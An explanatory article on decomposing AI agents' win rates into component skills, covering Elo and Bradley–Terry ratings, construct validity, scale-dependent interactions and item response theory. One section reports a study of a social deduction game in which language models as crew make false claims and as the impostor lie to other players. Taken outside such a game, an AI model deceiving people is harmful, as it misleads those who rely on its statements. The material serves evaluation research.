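# Decomposing AI agents' win rates into component skills

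## Win rates, ratings and hidden skills

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as moves in a game, edits to a code base or messages to a customer. Most current agents run on a large language model. Researchers usually summarize an agent's performance with a single number, its win rate. This is the share of games it wins or, if it has no opponent, the share of tasks it solves. A win rate depends on many abilities. An agent that books a trip has to understand the request, plan the route, use a search tool and remember what it found, and a failure at any of these can make the booking fail. Decomposing a win rate means working out which abilities produced it and how much each one contributed.

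The methods for decomposing win rates into component skills come mostly from psychology and statistics. Psychologists have inferred abilities from test scores for more than a century, and statisticians have rated chess players and sports teams from their results for nearly as long.

### A game of tactics and communication

For example, in one board game, several players each command armies on a map. Before every turn, they talk in private, propose alliances and make promises that the rules don't require them to keep. Then they all write down their moves, which take effect at the same time. A player can get ahead through tactics, by reading the map well, or through communication, by getting other players to do useful things.

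Diplomacy is the best-known game of this kind. Seven players play European powers on the eve of the First World War and compete to capture territories called supply centers. The game appeals to researchers because players may write whatever they like to each other, and an observer can compare their words with their moves. For example, if Germany promises England that it will sail to Sweden, the observer can check the promise against Germany's written order. An agent can also win without much diplomatic skill. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that the agent Cicero beat human players through strategy but remained weak at persuasion and deception.

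Two agents can have the same win rate but different skills. If each wins 40% of its seven-player games, where equal players would win about 14%, one could be a superb tactician whom nobody believes, and the other a mediocre tactician who talks its neighbours into fighting each other.

Communication may itself need to be split into separate skills, since an agent may be good at one and poor at another. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studies games in which some players have secret roles. It separately scores how well an agent works out those roles and how well it influences other players. To measure influence, the software records what each public message was meant to achieve, such as votes against a suspect, and then checks whether the other players' later decisions moved that way. This score may overstate the agent's influence,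 since a player who votes as the agent wished might have done so anyway.

### What a single number leaves out

Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *QUACK*, measured how far winning and a particular skill can come apart. In their game, five crew members and one hidden impostor move between ten rooms, then hold meetings at which they accuse each other and vote somebody out. The software logs every step, so the researchers could check each statement about who was where. GPT-5.5 was the strongest crew of the three models they compared and won 81.1% of its games, but 16.4% of its checkable claims about places and sightings were false. Claude Opus 4.7 won less often, 74.4% of the time, and only 11.5% of its claims were false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won exactly 70.0% of their games as the crew against a GPT-5.5 impostor. Claude made 8.8% of its accusations with no supporting observation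 or testimony, and Gemini made 15.4%. (Each pairing played only 30 games, so the exact gap is uncertain.)

A developer who looks only at the 81.1% has no reason to work on the agent's memory for places, which seems to have a lot of room for improvement.

Safety evaluators will be most interested in the impostor role, because it involves deception. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 32.2% of its games as the impostor, the most of the three models, but this doesn't necessarily mean it lies skilfully. Only 2.0% of its false claims were close to the truth, and the rest flatly contradicted the log. Weak opponents also account for some of the impostors' success. Across all the models, after a meeting in which the impostor told a checkable lie, the crew voted it out only about three-quarters of the time. Still, the lies may not be as crude as they look, because players cannot see the log and may believe a claim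 that contradicts it. Yuan and colleagues leave the question of how convincing the lies were to later work with human players.

A company choosing an agent needs to know whether it will cope with work that no benchmark covered. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare this to judging a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts is of little use if nobody recorded the height of the bar, whereas knowing that the athlete clears two metres and fails above it allows a prediction about any future jump. They also argue that a weaker system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one with unpredictable failures, because staff know which cases to check.

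Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, illustrates the general point with mathematics. People who use a model care whether it can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes.

### From win rates to ratings

A more basic problem with raw win rates is that they depend on the opposition. An agent that wins 80% of its games against beginners may be worse than one that wins half its games against experts. Rating models correct for opponents' strength and use a different scale from percentages.

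If an agent wins with probability p, its odds of winning are p/(1−p). A win rate of 80% gives odds of 4, or four wins for every loss. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1−p)). It is 0 at a win rate of 50%, 1.39 at 80% and −1.39 at 20%, and it has no upper or lower limit. A 10-point rise in win rate adds 0.41 to the logit when it starts from 50%, but 2.50 when it starts from 89%. The effects of two skills can therefore seem to add up on one scale but not on the other.

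The Bradley–Terry model gives each player i a single strength, θᵢ, and assumes that the logit of i beating j is the difference between their strengths. In terms of probability:

P(i beats j) = σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ turns a logit back into a probability. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. The paper also collects the many arguments that lead to the model. One of the simplest assumes that odds multiply, so if A's odds against B are 2 and B's odds against C are 3, then A's odds against C should be 6. Giving each player one strength and applying this rule to every trio of players yields the Bradley–Terry formula.

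Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same model on another scale. Write γᵢ for e raised to the power θᵢ. The Elo rating is then Rᵢ = 400 log₁₀ γᵢ, and the formula becomes:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/400))

Take a gap of 100 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.25, and 10 to the power 0.25 is 1.78, which is the stronger player's odds. Odds of 1.78 correspond to a probability of 1.78/2.78, or 64%. Other gaps work the same way:

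| Rating gap | Odds | Logit | Chance that the stronger player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 10.00 | 2.30 | 91% |

The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), publishes nearly the same conversion in its regulations, with an expected score of 0.64 for a gap of 99 to 106 points. "Expected score" is the more exact term when draws are possible, because a draw counts as half a win. FIDE describes the scale as arbitrary. Adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any predictions, so a rating is meaningful only relative to others from the same pool.

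*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fits this model to 39 language models that played ten games on Game Arena, a platform for matches between AI models. Gemini 4 Carbon comes first with a rating of 424, and GPT-6 Luna comes last with 78. By the formula above, that gap gives Gemini an expected score of about 88% against Luna. The limitations the researchers list include the main assumption, that a model has the same strength in chess, poker, bargaining and word association.

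Two of their models suggest what the assumption can cost. In an earlier snapshot, Claude Opus 5 had a rating of 247.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol one of 243.3, which makes a match between them close to a coin toss. But Opus 5 won their match-ups in every combinatorial board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and took the poker match by 118 to 82. Equal ratings concealed opposite strengths. (Or, in part, opposite habits. Each model also spent around two to three times as many reasoning tokens per turn as the other in the kind of game where it did better, so some of the difference may be effort.)

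Some of this loss comes from the model's arithmetic. Hamilton and colleagues explain that, when the schedule of matches is fixed, Bradley–Terry ratings depend on the results only through each player's total number of wins. Suppose that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Reversing all three results would leave every rating the same. Yet who beat whom might reveal differences in skill if, for example, A's tactics work against B but fail against C.

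### Latent variables, component skills and construct validity

The strength θ in the Bradley–Terry model is a latent variable, meaning a quantity that analysts infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. Spectators see only moves, messages and results. An agent's tactical ability and its ability to communicate would also be latent variables.

A component skill is an ability that contributes to the outcome and could in principle vary while the other abilities stay fixed. In Diplomacy, tactics is a component skill if an agent could read the map better than the current one and still talk to other players in exactly the same way. An agent's win rate when it plays France may be worth knowing, but it isn't a component skill, because it is an outcome that depends on several abilities, just as the overall win rate does.

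Not every latent variable is a component skill. Statistical software will estimate as many latent variables as the analyst requests, and labeling one "reasoning" does not show that it measures reasoning. In the benchmark data that Kearns studied, the main latent variable that standard methods extracted appeared to reflect mostly model size.

This is the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is said to measure. The classic statement of the idea is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which uses "construct" for an attribute that an investigator assumes to exist and to affect test performance. In one of its examples, a test score correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. Saying that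 the test measures proneness to anxiety is a much larger claim, because the score might reflect academic ambition instead. The investigator then has to look for evidence that favors one explanation over the other. If the score also correlates with friends' ratings of how tense a student is, and has almost no relation to the student's career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

Agents raise the same difficulty. A high score on a negotiation test might reflect persuasiveness, the arithmetic needed to spot a good deal, or familiarity with the test from training data. Formal checks can help distinguish these explanations, but benchmark makers often give no evidence for their interpretation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct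 validity. In 61.2% of cases, the benchmark's target was defined as a composite. "Agentic capabilities", for instance, included recognising what a user intends and producing correctly structured output. The paper recommends measuring the parts of a composite separately. It also warns that benchmarks can require abilities they aren't meant to test. For example, 21.1% required a specific output format, and a model that struggles with the format loses marks even if its reasoning is correct.

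### Where evidence for a split comes from

An analyst who wants to divide a win rate between tactics and communication can use evidence from patterns across many agents and tasks, judgements about what the tasks demand, and experiments on the agent itself.

Inferring skills from score patterns requires a large table of results. Suppose that agents which do well at one negotiation task tend to do well at the others, but their results on map puzzles vary separately. Two latent variables would then describe the table better than one. This approach needs no theory of how any agent works, but it does need agents whose skills vary somewhat independently. If every agent with better tactics also communicates better, perhaps because both skills improve as models grow, the table contains little evidence to distinguish them.

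*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses written rubrics to rate how much of various abilities each benchmark question requires, then predicts an agent's success on new questions from those ratings. Prunty and colleagues adopt the method with a scale from 0 (the ability is not needed) to 5 (a very high level is needed). An agent that fails whenever the demand for communication rises above 3, even when the tactics are easy, has a fairly clear weakness in communication. However, raters may judge what a task would demand of a person rather than of an AI agent. Prunty and colleagues note that a language model may pass a test of understanding other minds by matching it to similar tests in its training data.

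In an experiment, a researcher changes the agent without changing the game. They can block the agent's messages, replace them with random ones, or swap the part that plans its moves, and then have it play the same opponents again. This shows how the change to the agent affects its win rate, which neither correlations nor ratings can establish by themselves. But the result applies to one agent, against particular opponents, with its other skills at their present level. Blocking messages may not hurt a player whose armies are nearly gone, since the others already had little use for its promises, but it could greatly reduce the chances of a player whose support the others still want.

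## When an outcome can be split into separate skills

Blocking an agent's messages reduces its wins more in some situations than in others. When the effect of one skill on the outcome depends on the level of another, statisticians say the two interact. Interactions make it hard to divide a win rate into parts, because each skill no longer contributes a fixed number of wins. However, the same results can show an interaction on one scale and none on another.

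Write P(t, c) for the win probability of an agent with tactical skill t and communication skill c. The two skills are separable if there is a scale on which the outcome is a sum of one function per skill:

M(P(t, c)) = f(t) + g(c)

M can be any function that rises whenever P rises, so it can stretch or compress the scale but can't change the order of the outcomes. On the new scale, a given improvement in communication adds the same amount whatever the agent's tactics. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) define an additive table of data in the same way, as one where some rescaling makes every cell the sum of a row part and a column part. The Bradley–Terry model also has this form, with the logit as its scale.

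### One table on three scales

Suppose that researchers could switch each skill on or off in the same agent, and that they measured these win rates:

| | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| Without tactics | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| With tactics | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The effect of adding communication depends on how they express it:

| Scale | Effect without tactics | Effect with tactics |
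|---|---|---|
| Probability | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| Logit | +0.81 | +1.79 |
| Logarithm of probability | +0.69 | +0.69 |

Communication doubles the win rate in both cases, and tactics quadruples it. Multiplying a number by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to its natural logarithm (0.69 for doubling), so the skills are separable on the logarithm of probability, but not on probability itself or on the logit. The pattern can't continue forever, because an agent that wins 80% of its games can't double its win rate.

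VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that two factors that both affect an outcome must interact in differences, in ratios or in both, so finding an interaction on some scale is not much of a discovery. The interaction can also be positive on one scale and negative on the other. In one of their examples, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The joint effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects but smaller than their product, so the interaction is positive in differences and negative in ratios.

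The right scale depends on the purpose. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both, but 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. Likewise, a developer who can improve the communication of only one agent should choose the one with good tactics, because it would gain 40 wins per 100 games while the other would gain 10, a difference that taking logarithms would hide.

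### Whether any scale will do

If each skill helps at both levels of the other, a 2×2 table can't show that they are inseparable. An analyst can always build a scale on which their effects add up by putting "neither" at 0, giving "tactics only" and "communication only" positive values in the order of their win rates, and putting "both" at the sum of those values. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* describes a related problem in memory experiments, where transforming the scores can remove or create an interaction of this kind.

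Some interactions between skills remain however the outcome is rescaled. Suppose sending messages wins allies for a strong tactician but draws attacks on a weak one. Stretching the scale can't turn a gain into a loss, so the two skills can't be separated. The same is true if messages help the strong tactician and make no difference to the weak one.

With three levels of each skill, a table can rule out separability even when every improvement helps:

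| | Weak communication | Medium communication | Strong communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak tactics | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Medium tactics | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Strong tactics | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

For an agent weak at both skills, one step up in communication brings the win rate to 0.25, while one step up in tactics brings it only to 0.20. From the middle of the table, a step in communication also helps more (0.65 against 0.55). If the effects of the two skills added up on some scale, two steps in communication would therefore help more than two steps in tactics. But from the bottom level, two steps in communication lead to 0.30 and two in tactics lead to 0.45, so the effects don't add up on any scale.

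Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation. Perline and colleagues point out that a table can pass it and still not be additive. They also used a computer to search for the scale that came closest to additivity in data on 490 parolees, each scored on nine yes-or-no items. The resulting estimates of people's "ability" to complete parole correlated 0.997 with those from a model that assumed the logit. This gives the logit some support as a default, although in a further check, the estimated difficulty of six of the nine items differed between high and low scorers.

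### What share of the wins is due to communication?

In the 2×2 table, having both skills instead of neither raises the win rate by 0.70. VanderWeele and Knol divide a joint effect like this into three parts. Tactics alone contributes 0.30, communication alone contributes 0.10, and the remaining 0.30 is the interaction, which appears only when the agent has both skills.

Communication's share of the gain depends on how much of the interaction is assigned to it. The share is 14% with none of the interaction, 57% with all of it, and 36% with half, which is the split Shapley values give for two components. On the logarithmic scale there is no interaction, and communication's share is exactly a third.

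Another approach is to measure the share of wins the agent loses when a skill is removed. Removing communication lowers the full agent's win rate from 0.80 to 0.40, a loss of half its wins. Removing tactics lowers it to 0.20, a loss of three-quarters. These shares add up to 125% because many wins needed both skills, and the method counts those wins twice. All of these calculations are correct, so a claim that communication accounts for some percentage of an agent's wins means little unless the analyst states the scale and the comparison.

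### Compensatory and conjunctive skills

Skills are compensatory if strength in one makes up for weakness in another. They are conjunctive if the agent needs each of them. A simple model of each kind, using the function σ that turns a logit into a probability, is:

Compensatory: P = σ(t + c − d)

Conjunctive: P = σ(t − a) × σ(c − b)

Here d is the difficulty of the task as a whole, while a and b are its difficulties for tactics and communication. If all three are 0, the compensatory model gives a 50% chance to both a specialist, with tactics at 2 and communication at −2, and an all-rounder, with both skills at 0. The conjunctive model gives the specialist 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%, and the all-rounder 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

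The compensatory model is separable on the logit scale, and the conjunctive model is separable on the log-probability scale. A stricter conjunctive model, in which the win probability equals the lower of two skill levels, is not separable on any scale. In that model, better communication does not raise the win probability of an agent whose tactics are weaker than its communication.

Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x as an example of a conjunctive problem, because solving it takes skill with both fractions and equations. To study the effect of assuming the wrong rule, they simulated a million test-takers answering 120 problems, 100 of which required two skills together, and fitted a compensatory model, in which strength in one skill can make up for weakness in the other. For test-takers in the top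 quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the model underestimated the stronger skill by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. The same error could affect an agent that has excellent tactics but that other players don't believe, because its lost games would count partly against its tactics.

The mistake is also hard to notice when skills are strongly correlated. There are then few specialists, and the two models' predictions differ mostly for specialists.

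### Why one win rate cannot identify two skills

Suppose that to win, an agent must both survive on the board (with probability t) and secure an ally (with probability c). If the two are independent, its win probability is t × c. An agent with t = 0.9 and c = 0.4 wins 36% of its games, and so does one with t = 0.6 and c = 0.6. With more games of the same kind, we could estimate the 36% more precisely, but we still couldn't distinguish the two agents. Any t between 0.36 and 1 is consistent with that win rate, as long as c equals 0.36/t.

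So two skills can be separable without being identifiable. The logarithm of this win rate is exactly log t + log c, but different values of t and c can give the same sum. The individual values matter to anyone trying to improve the agent, because perfect communication would raise the first agent's win rate to 90% and the second's to only 60%.

The product rule can give the wrong win rate when the figures are averages over many games. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, notes that the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two quantities are uncorrelated. Suppose half of an agent's games are easy, with t and c both at 0.9, and half are hard, with both at 0.3. Each skill averages 0.6, so multiplying the averages gives a win rate of 36%. The actual win rate is 45%, the average of 81% and 9%.

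The 2×2 table contains more information than a single win rate, but it doesn't show how good the agent is at either skill. Its four numbers fit an agent whose t rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and whose c rises from 0.5 to 1, but they fit equally well if t rises from 0.25 to 1 and c from 0.4 to 0.8. The table establishes only that tactics multiplies the win rate by four and communication by two.

### Variation that can identify the split

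One remedy is to add tasks with different demands. If the two agents that each win 36% of their games also play a version without messages, in which only survival matters, the first should win 90% and the second 60%. This assumes that tactics work equally well in both versions. If planning is easier without messages, the new task adds another unknown.

Adding more tasks doesn't help if they all need the skills in the same proportions. In the compensatory model above, only the sum t + c affects the result, so an agent with skills of 2 and −2 would match one with 0 and 0 on every task, however many tasks there were. A task that gives tactics twice the weight would separate them. (When the analyst must estimate the weights as well, different sets of skills can fit equally well, a problem that statisticians call rotation.)

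*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from three families on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. Some types concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now. Others concern which situations the planner could ever reach, or which facts must become true in every successful plan. A conjunctive statistical model with two skills predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 84.7% for a model with one skill. The two-skill model also did best on two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters.

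A two-skill compensatory model predicted held-out answers only slightly better than the one-skill model, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that neither planning skill can fully make up for the other. But their compensatory model weighted both skills equally on every problem, so only the sum of the skills mattered, which made it equivalent to a one-skill model with extra parameters. Their results favor two conjunctive skills over one skill, but they don't rule out two compensatory skills whose weights differ between tasks.

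Evaluators can also separate skills by changing the opponents or the agent's role instead of the task. An agent has to rely on tactics against players who ignore all messages, so comparing those results with its results against players who listen shows what its messages add. In games with secret roles, the same agent can play sometimes as an investigator and sometimes as an impostor. These comparisons are harder to interpret if the new opponents are also stronger or weaker tacticians, or if the new role calls for different tactics.

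Researchers can also intervene on the agent. Sternberg distinguishes pure measures, which reflect one process, from composite measures, which reflect several. A win rate is composite, so researchers need to test every combination of skill changes, as in the 2×2 table, to see whether the effect of one change depends on the other. They also need a hypothesis about whether the skills' contributions add or multiply.

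### Skills that always develop together

If tactics and communication always improve together as models grow, it is tempting to say that they are one skill.

Under Sternberg's criterion, two processes are separate if it is possible to change each without changing the other, even if they usually change together. People with long left legs nearly always have long right legs, but a surgeon could lengthen one and leave the other alone. Likewise, two skills may correlate across agents only because the same training improves both.

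Sternberg gives an example of good evidence for separate processes, an experiment by Seth Roberts in which rats pressed a lever for food that became available after a fixed delay. Lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds made their pressing peak 20 seconds later but barely changed the peak rate. Making food available on 80% of trials instead of 20% raised the peak rate by 42 presses a minute but shifted its timing by only about a second. This suggests that separate processes control when a rat presses and how fast.

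A change that affects only one measure is weaker evidence. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's work, points out that experimenters often need to reason backwards from patterns in the data to the number of processes. Those patterns can be misleading. Suppose an agent uses a single skill on two tasks, and that skill improves by 2 logits. Success on a medium task might rise from 50% to 88%, while success on a very easy one rises only from 98.2% to 99.8%. It would look as if the easy task used a separate skill that hadn't changed.

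Two different improvements provide a stronger test. Suppose one raises only the first score and the other raises only the second. If neither score ever falls as a skill rises, that single skill can't explain both results, because whichever change improved it more would have raised both scores.

Huang and colleagues report roughly this pattern. Letting models reason step by step raised their estimated skill at judging single steps by 1.81, while their estimated skill at working out what is reachable changed by −0.39. Giving a model a verified list of the reachable situations raised its skill at working out what is reachable, with no clear change in its skill at judging single steps. With the list, one model's accuracy on questions about reachable situations rose from 56.9% to 70.0%. Irrelevant text of the same length had no such effect.

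The evidence has gaps. The interval for the change in the first skill included zero, but Sternberg warns against treating an imprecise result as proof that nothing changed. Accuracy fell slightly, from 53.8% to 52.3%, on questions about facts that every plan must pass through, which supposedly need the second skill. Supplying the list also removed part of the model's task. When the model had to write a program to produce such a list, its accuracy on the reachability questions fell to 35.4%. The intervention is therefore better evidence that the tasks make two separate demands than that one of the model's own abilities can be improved without changing the other.

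## Item response theory with one ability and with several

Measuring an agent's skills separately requires results on tasks that depend on those skills in different proportions. Item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for exams, uses one table of successes and failures to estimate agents' skills together with how much each task depends on each skill. Each row is an agent, and each column is an item, meaning a single question, task or game.

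### One ability

The one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(success) = σ(θ − b)

The Rasch model is the Bradley–Terry model with the item as the opponent. An agent whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time, and an agent whose ability is one logit higher succeeds 73% of the time.

*CWE-bench* (2026) fits this model to 11 agents that each attempted 250 computer-security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top four agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five. The model assumes that the gaps between these groups, measured in logits, are the same on every task. On a task two logits harder, the top group should therefore succeed about 31% of the time and the bottom group about 9%.

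Because every agent made the same attempts, ranking them by ability gives the same order as ranking them by raw success rate. The model adds a common scale for agents and tasks. For example, 66 of the tasks have an estimated difficulty above the strongest agent's ability, so even that agent is expected to fail them more often than not.

The one-parameter model also assumes that every item separates strong agents from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each item a discrimination, a:

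P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

For an item of difficulty 0, discrimination has this effect:

| Discrimination | Weaker agent (θ = −1) | Stronger agent (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 62% |
| 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% |

As with Elo ratings, the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the discriminations. Analysts usually set the scale by giving the abilities an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A shortage of test-takers is harder to fix. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that an exam board may have thousands of students, but a benchmark often has only tens or hundreds of models, and asking the same model again doesn't add a new test-taker.

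### Choosing items and finding faulty ones

Evaluators can use the two-parameter model to choose items. An item's information about an agent's ability is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the agent's chance of success. When a is 1, the information is 0.25 if the agent has an even chance of success and only 0.09 if it has a 90% chance. A good test therefore matches the difficulty of its items to the agent's ability.

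*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. It then tested six other models at many points during training, re-estimating ability after each answer and choosing the most informative item next. To check validity, it used each score to predict the model's rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. With 100 random items, predictions from accuracy were off by 16.9 places on average. Estimating ability from random items reduced the error to 10.6 places, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 8.7. Adaptive choice mattered more for stability, reducing the fluctuation between successive training checkpoints by about two-thirds.

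The adaptive method also rarely selects mislabeled items, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 items from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, contained 0.75 mislabeled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for such items directly, using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Their four-parameter model adds a floor c, for lucky guesses, and a ceiling d:

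P(success) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

On a hard item with a correct answer key, the probability of success approaches 1 as ability rises. If the key is wrong, stronger models are marked wrong more often. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, once with the probability of success approaching 1 at high ability and once with it approaching 0, and flagged the items that the second curve fitted better. Of the 200 items with the strongest evidence of mislabeling, 95% were mislabeled. In one, the answer labeled as better said that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan.

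That 95% may be somewhat too high, because GPT-5.4 classified items as mislabeled by combining the judgements of several strong models, and the method also flags items where strong models disagree with the answer key. The audit also gave a reason for caution about high scores. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the faulty keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them, in which case its estimated ability partly reflects familiarity with the test.

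### Several abilities

The multidimensional model gives each agent a list of abilities and each item a list of loadings, the weights with which the abilities enter:

P(success) = σ(a·θ − b), where a·θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …

(Since the subtraction comes after the weighting, b now combines an item's difficulty with its discrimination.)

Suppose that the first ability is tactics and the second is communication. A tactician has skills (2, 0), a communicator has skills (0, 2), and every item has b = 1. On an item with loadings (1, 1), both agents get 2 − 1 = 1, which gives each a 73% chance. An item with loadings (1, 0) needs only tactics. The tactician still gets 2 − 1 = 1 and succeeds 73% of the time, but the communicator gets 0 − 1 = −1 and succeeds 27% of the time. Items with different loadings can tell the two agents apart, but the problem of rotation remains when the analyst has to estimate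 the loadings too. Another analyst could describe the same data with different abilities, an "overall level" equal to half the sum of the two skills and a "tactical leaning" equal to half their difference:

| | Tactics, communication | Overall level, tactical leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Tactician's abilities | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Communicator's abilities | (0, 2) | (1, −1) |
| Loadings of the mixed item | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
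| Loadings of the tactics item | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |

Both descriptions give the same predictions. For example, the communicator's total on the tactics item is 0 in the first column and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second. The first analyst would report that the communicator has no tactical skill, and the second that the agents are equally good but differ in style. No additional results on these items could show which is right.

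### Stating which items need which skills

Analysts can rule out the second description by deciding in advance which skills each item needs. They record this in a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each item, a column for each skill, a 1 where the item needs the skill and a 0 where it doesn't:

| | Tactics | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| Map puzzle | 1 | 0 |
| Negotiation without a map | 0 | 1 |
| Full game | 1 | 1 |

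Each 0 fixes a loading at zero. The second description no longer fits, because it would give the map puzzle a loading on both of its axes. With items that need only tactics and items that need only communication, the analyst can change the units of the two abilities but can't mix them. Removing the negotiation row would leave tactics fixed, but "communication" could then include any amount of tactics unless the analyst made further assumptions. A table filled with 1s would put no restrictions on the loadings.

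Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, measured how much a Q-matrix helps, using results from 3,811 language models on 9,523 questions. They had GPT-4o-mini list the skills each question requires, then grouped its 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills. When they retrained their model from different random starting points, its estimates of each skill correlated 0.96 between runs, compared with about zero for a model without a Q-matrix. Rotating one run's abilities to match another's as closely as possible raised the second correlation only to between 0.10 and 0.43, so the arbitrary choice of axes explained only part of the instability. Rubric ratings of each task's demands could serve a similar purpose to the Q-matrix.

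The model with the Q-matrix was slightly less accurate on new questions, predicting 67.6% of results correctly, compared with 69.4% for the best version without one. Its estimates can also be stable but wrong, because a mistaken Q-matrix fixes the axes just as firmly as a correct one. Human annotators accepted 83.6% of a sample of the skill assignments. In addition, 30 of the 100 skills occurred in only one benchmark, which makes it difficult to distinguish those skills from familiarity with that benchmark's style of question.

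A Q-matrix can also describe conjunctive items, which require several skills together. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies one model of such items, DINA, to benchmarks. In DINA, an agent either has a skill or lacks it. An agent with all the skills an item requires succeeds with one probability, say 90%, and every other agent succeeds with a lower one, say 20%. On an item that requires both tactics and communication, an agent with only tactics would do no better than an agent with neither skill.

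### Whether extra abilities improve predictions

If additional abilities reflect something real, they should help predict results that weren't used to fit the model. The evidence is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues found that multidimensional models did worse than a separate one-ability model for each benchmark.

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, had more success with a broader collection of 65 language models and 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Their statistical model has three abilities, one of which affects every item. In each of 20 trials, they fitted it to 55 language models and tested it on the other ten. Given a new language model's answers to 16 well-chosen items, it predicted that model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. A one-ability model did about as well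 with 16 items, but with 128 items the three-ability model had a smaller error on every task. Its advantage also grew as the items came from more tasks, perhaps because the extra abilities are visible only when tasks differ enough. Most of these tasks were short questions with clear answers, so the three abilities may not cover what an agent needs for long projects.

Comparing AI models with people gives another reason to use several abilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. But most people do nearly perfectly on certain abstract puzzles and little better than chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models show the reverse, and no single ability can produce both orders. A 2026 version of the index therefore has four axes and includes nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. (This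 assumes that a benchmark measures the same skill in people as it does in AI models.)

The four-axis model's developers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and they had no Q-matrix. At first, repeated runs produced different axes. The developers then required experts to be at least as good as generalists at every skill, and added a prior that each new release in a family of AI models improves on the last. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, although four runs placed the human groups differently. The four-axis model predicted left-out scores better than a one-axis model did, but a conjunctive version did not converge.

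The developers named the axes afterwards, based on the benchmarks most closely aligned with each: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. People appear to lead on the last axis, but sparse data can mislead here, since no frontier model has taken the old benchmarks that define it. The agentic axis is probably not a single component skill. It is defined by benchmarks of long tasks, and if these all need planning, memory and tool use in similar proportions, the item response model can't separate those skills.

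### Finishing a game and winning it

Some losses have little to do with how well an agent plays. In *ChessArena* (2025), which tests language models at chess, a model's failure to produce a legal move decided more games than checkmate did (31.1% against 25.2%). In a win rate, both kinds of defeat count equally, and either one counts as a full win for the opponent.

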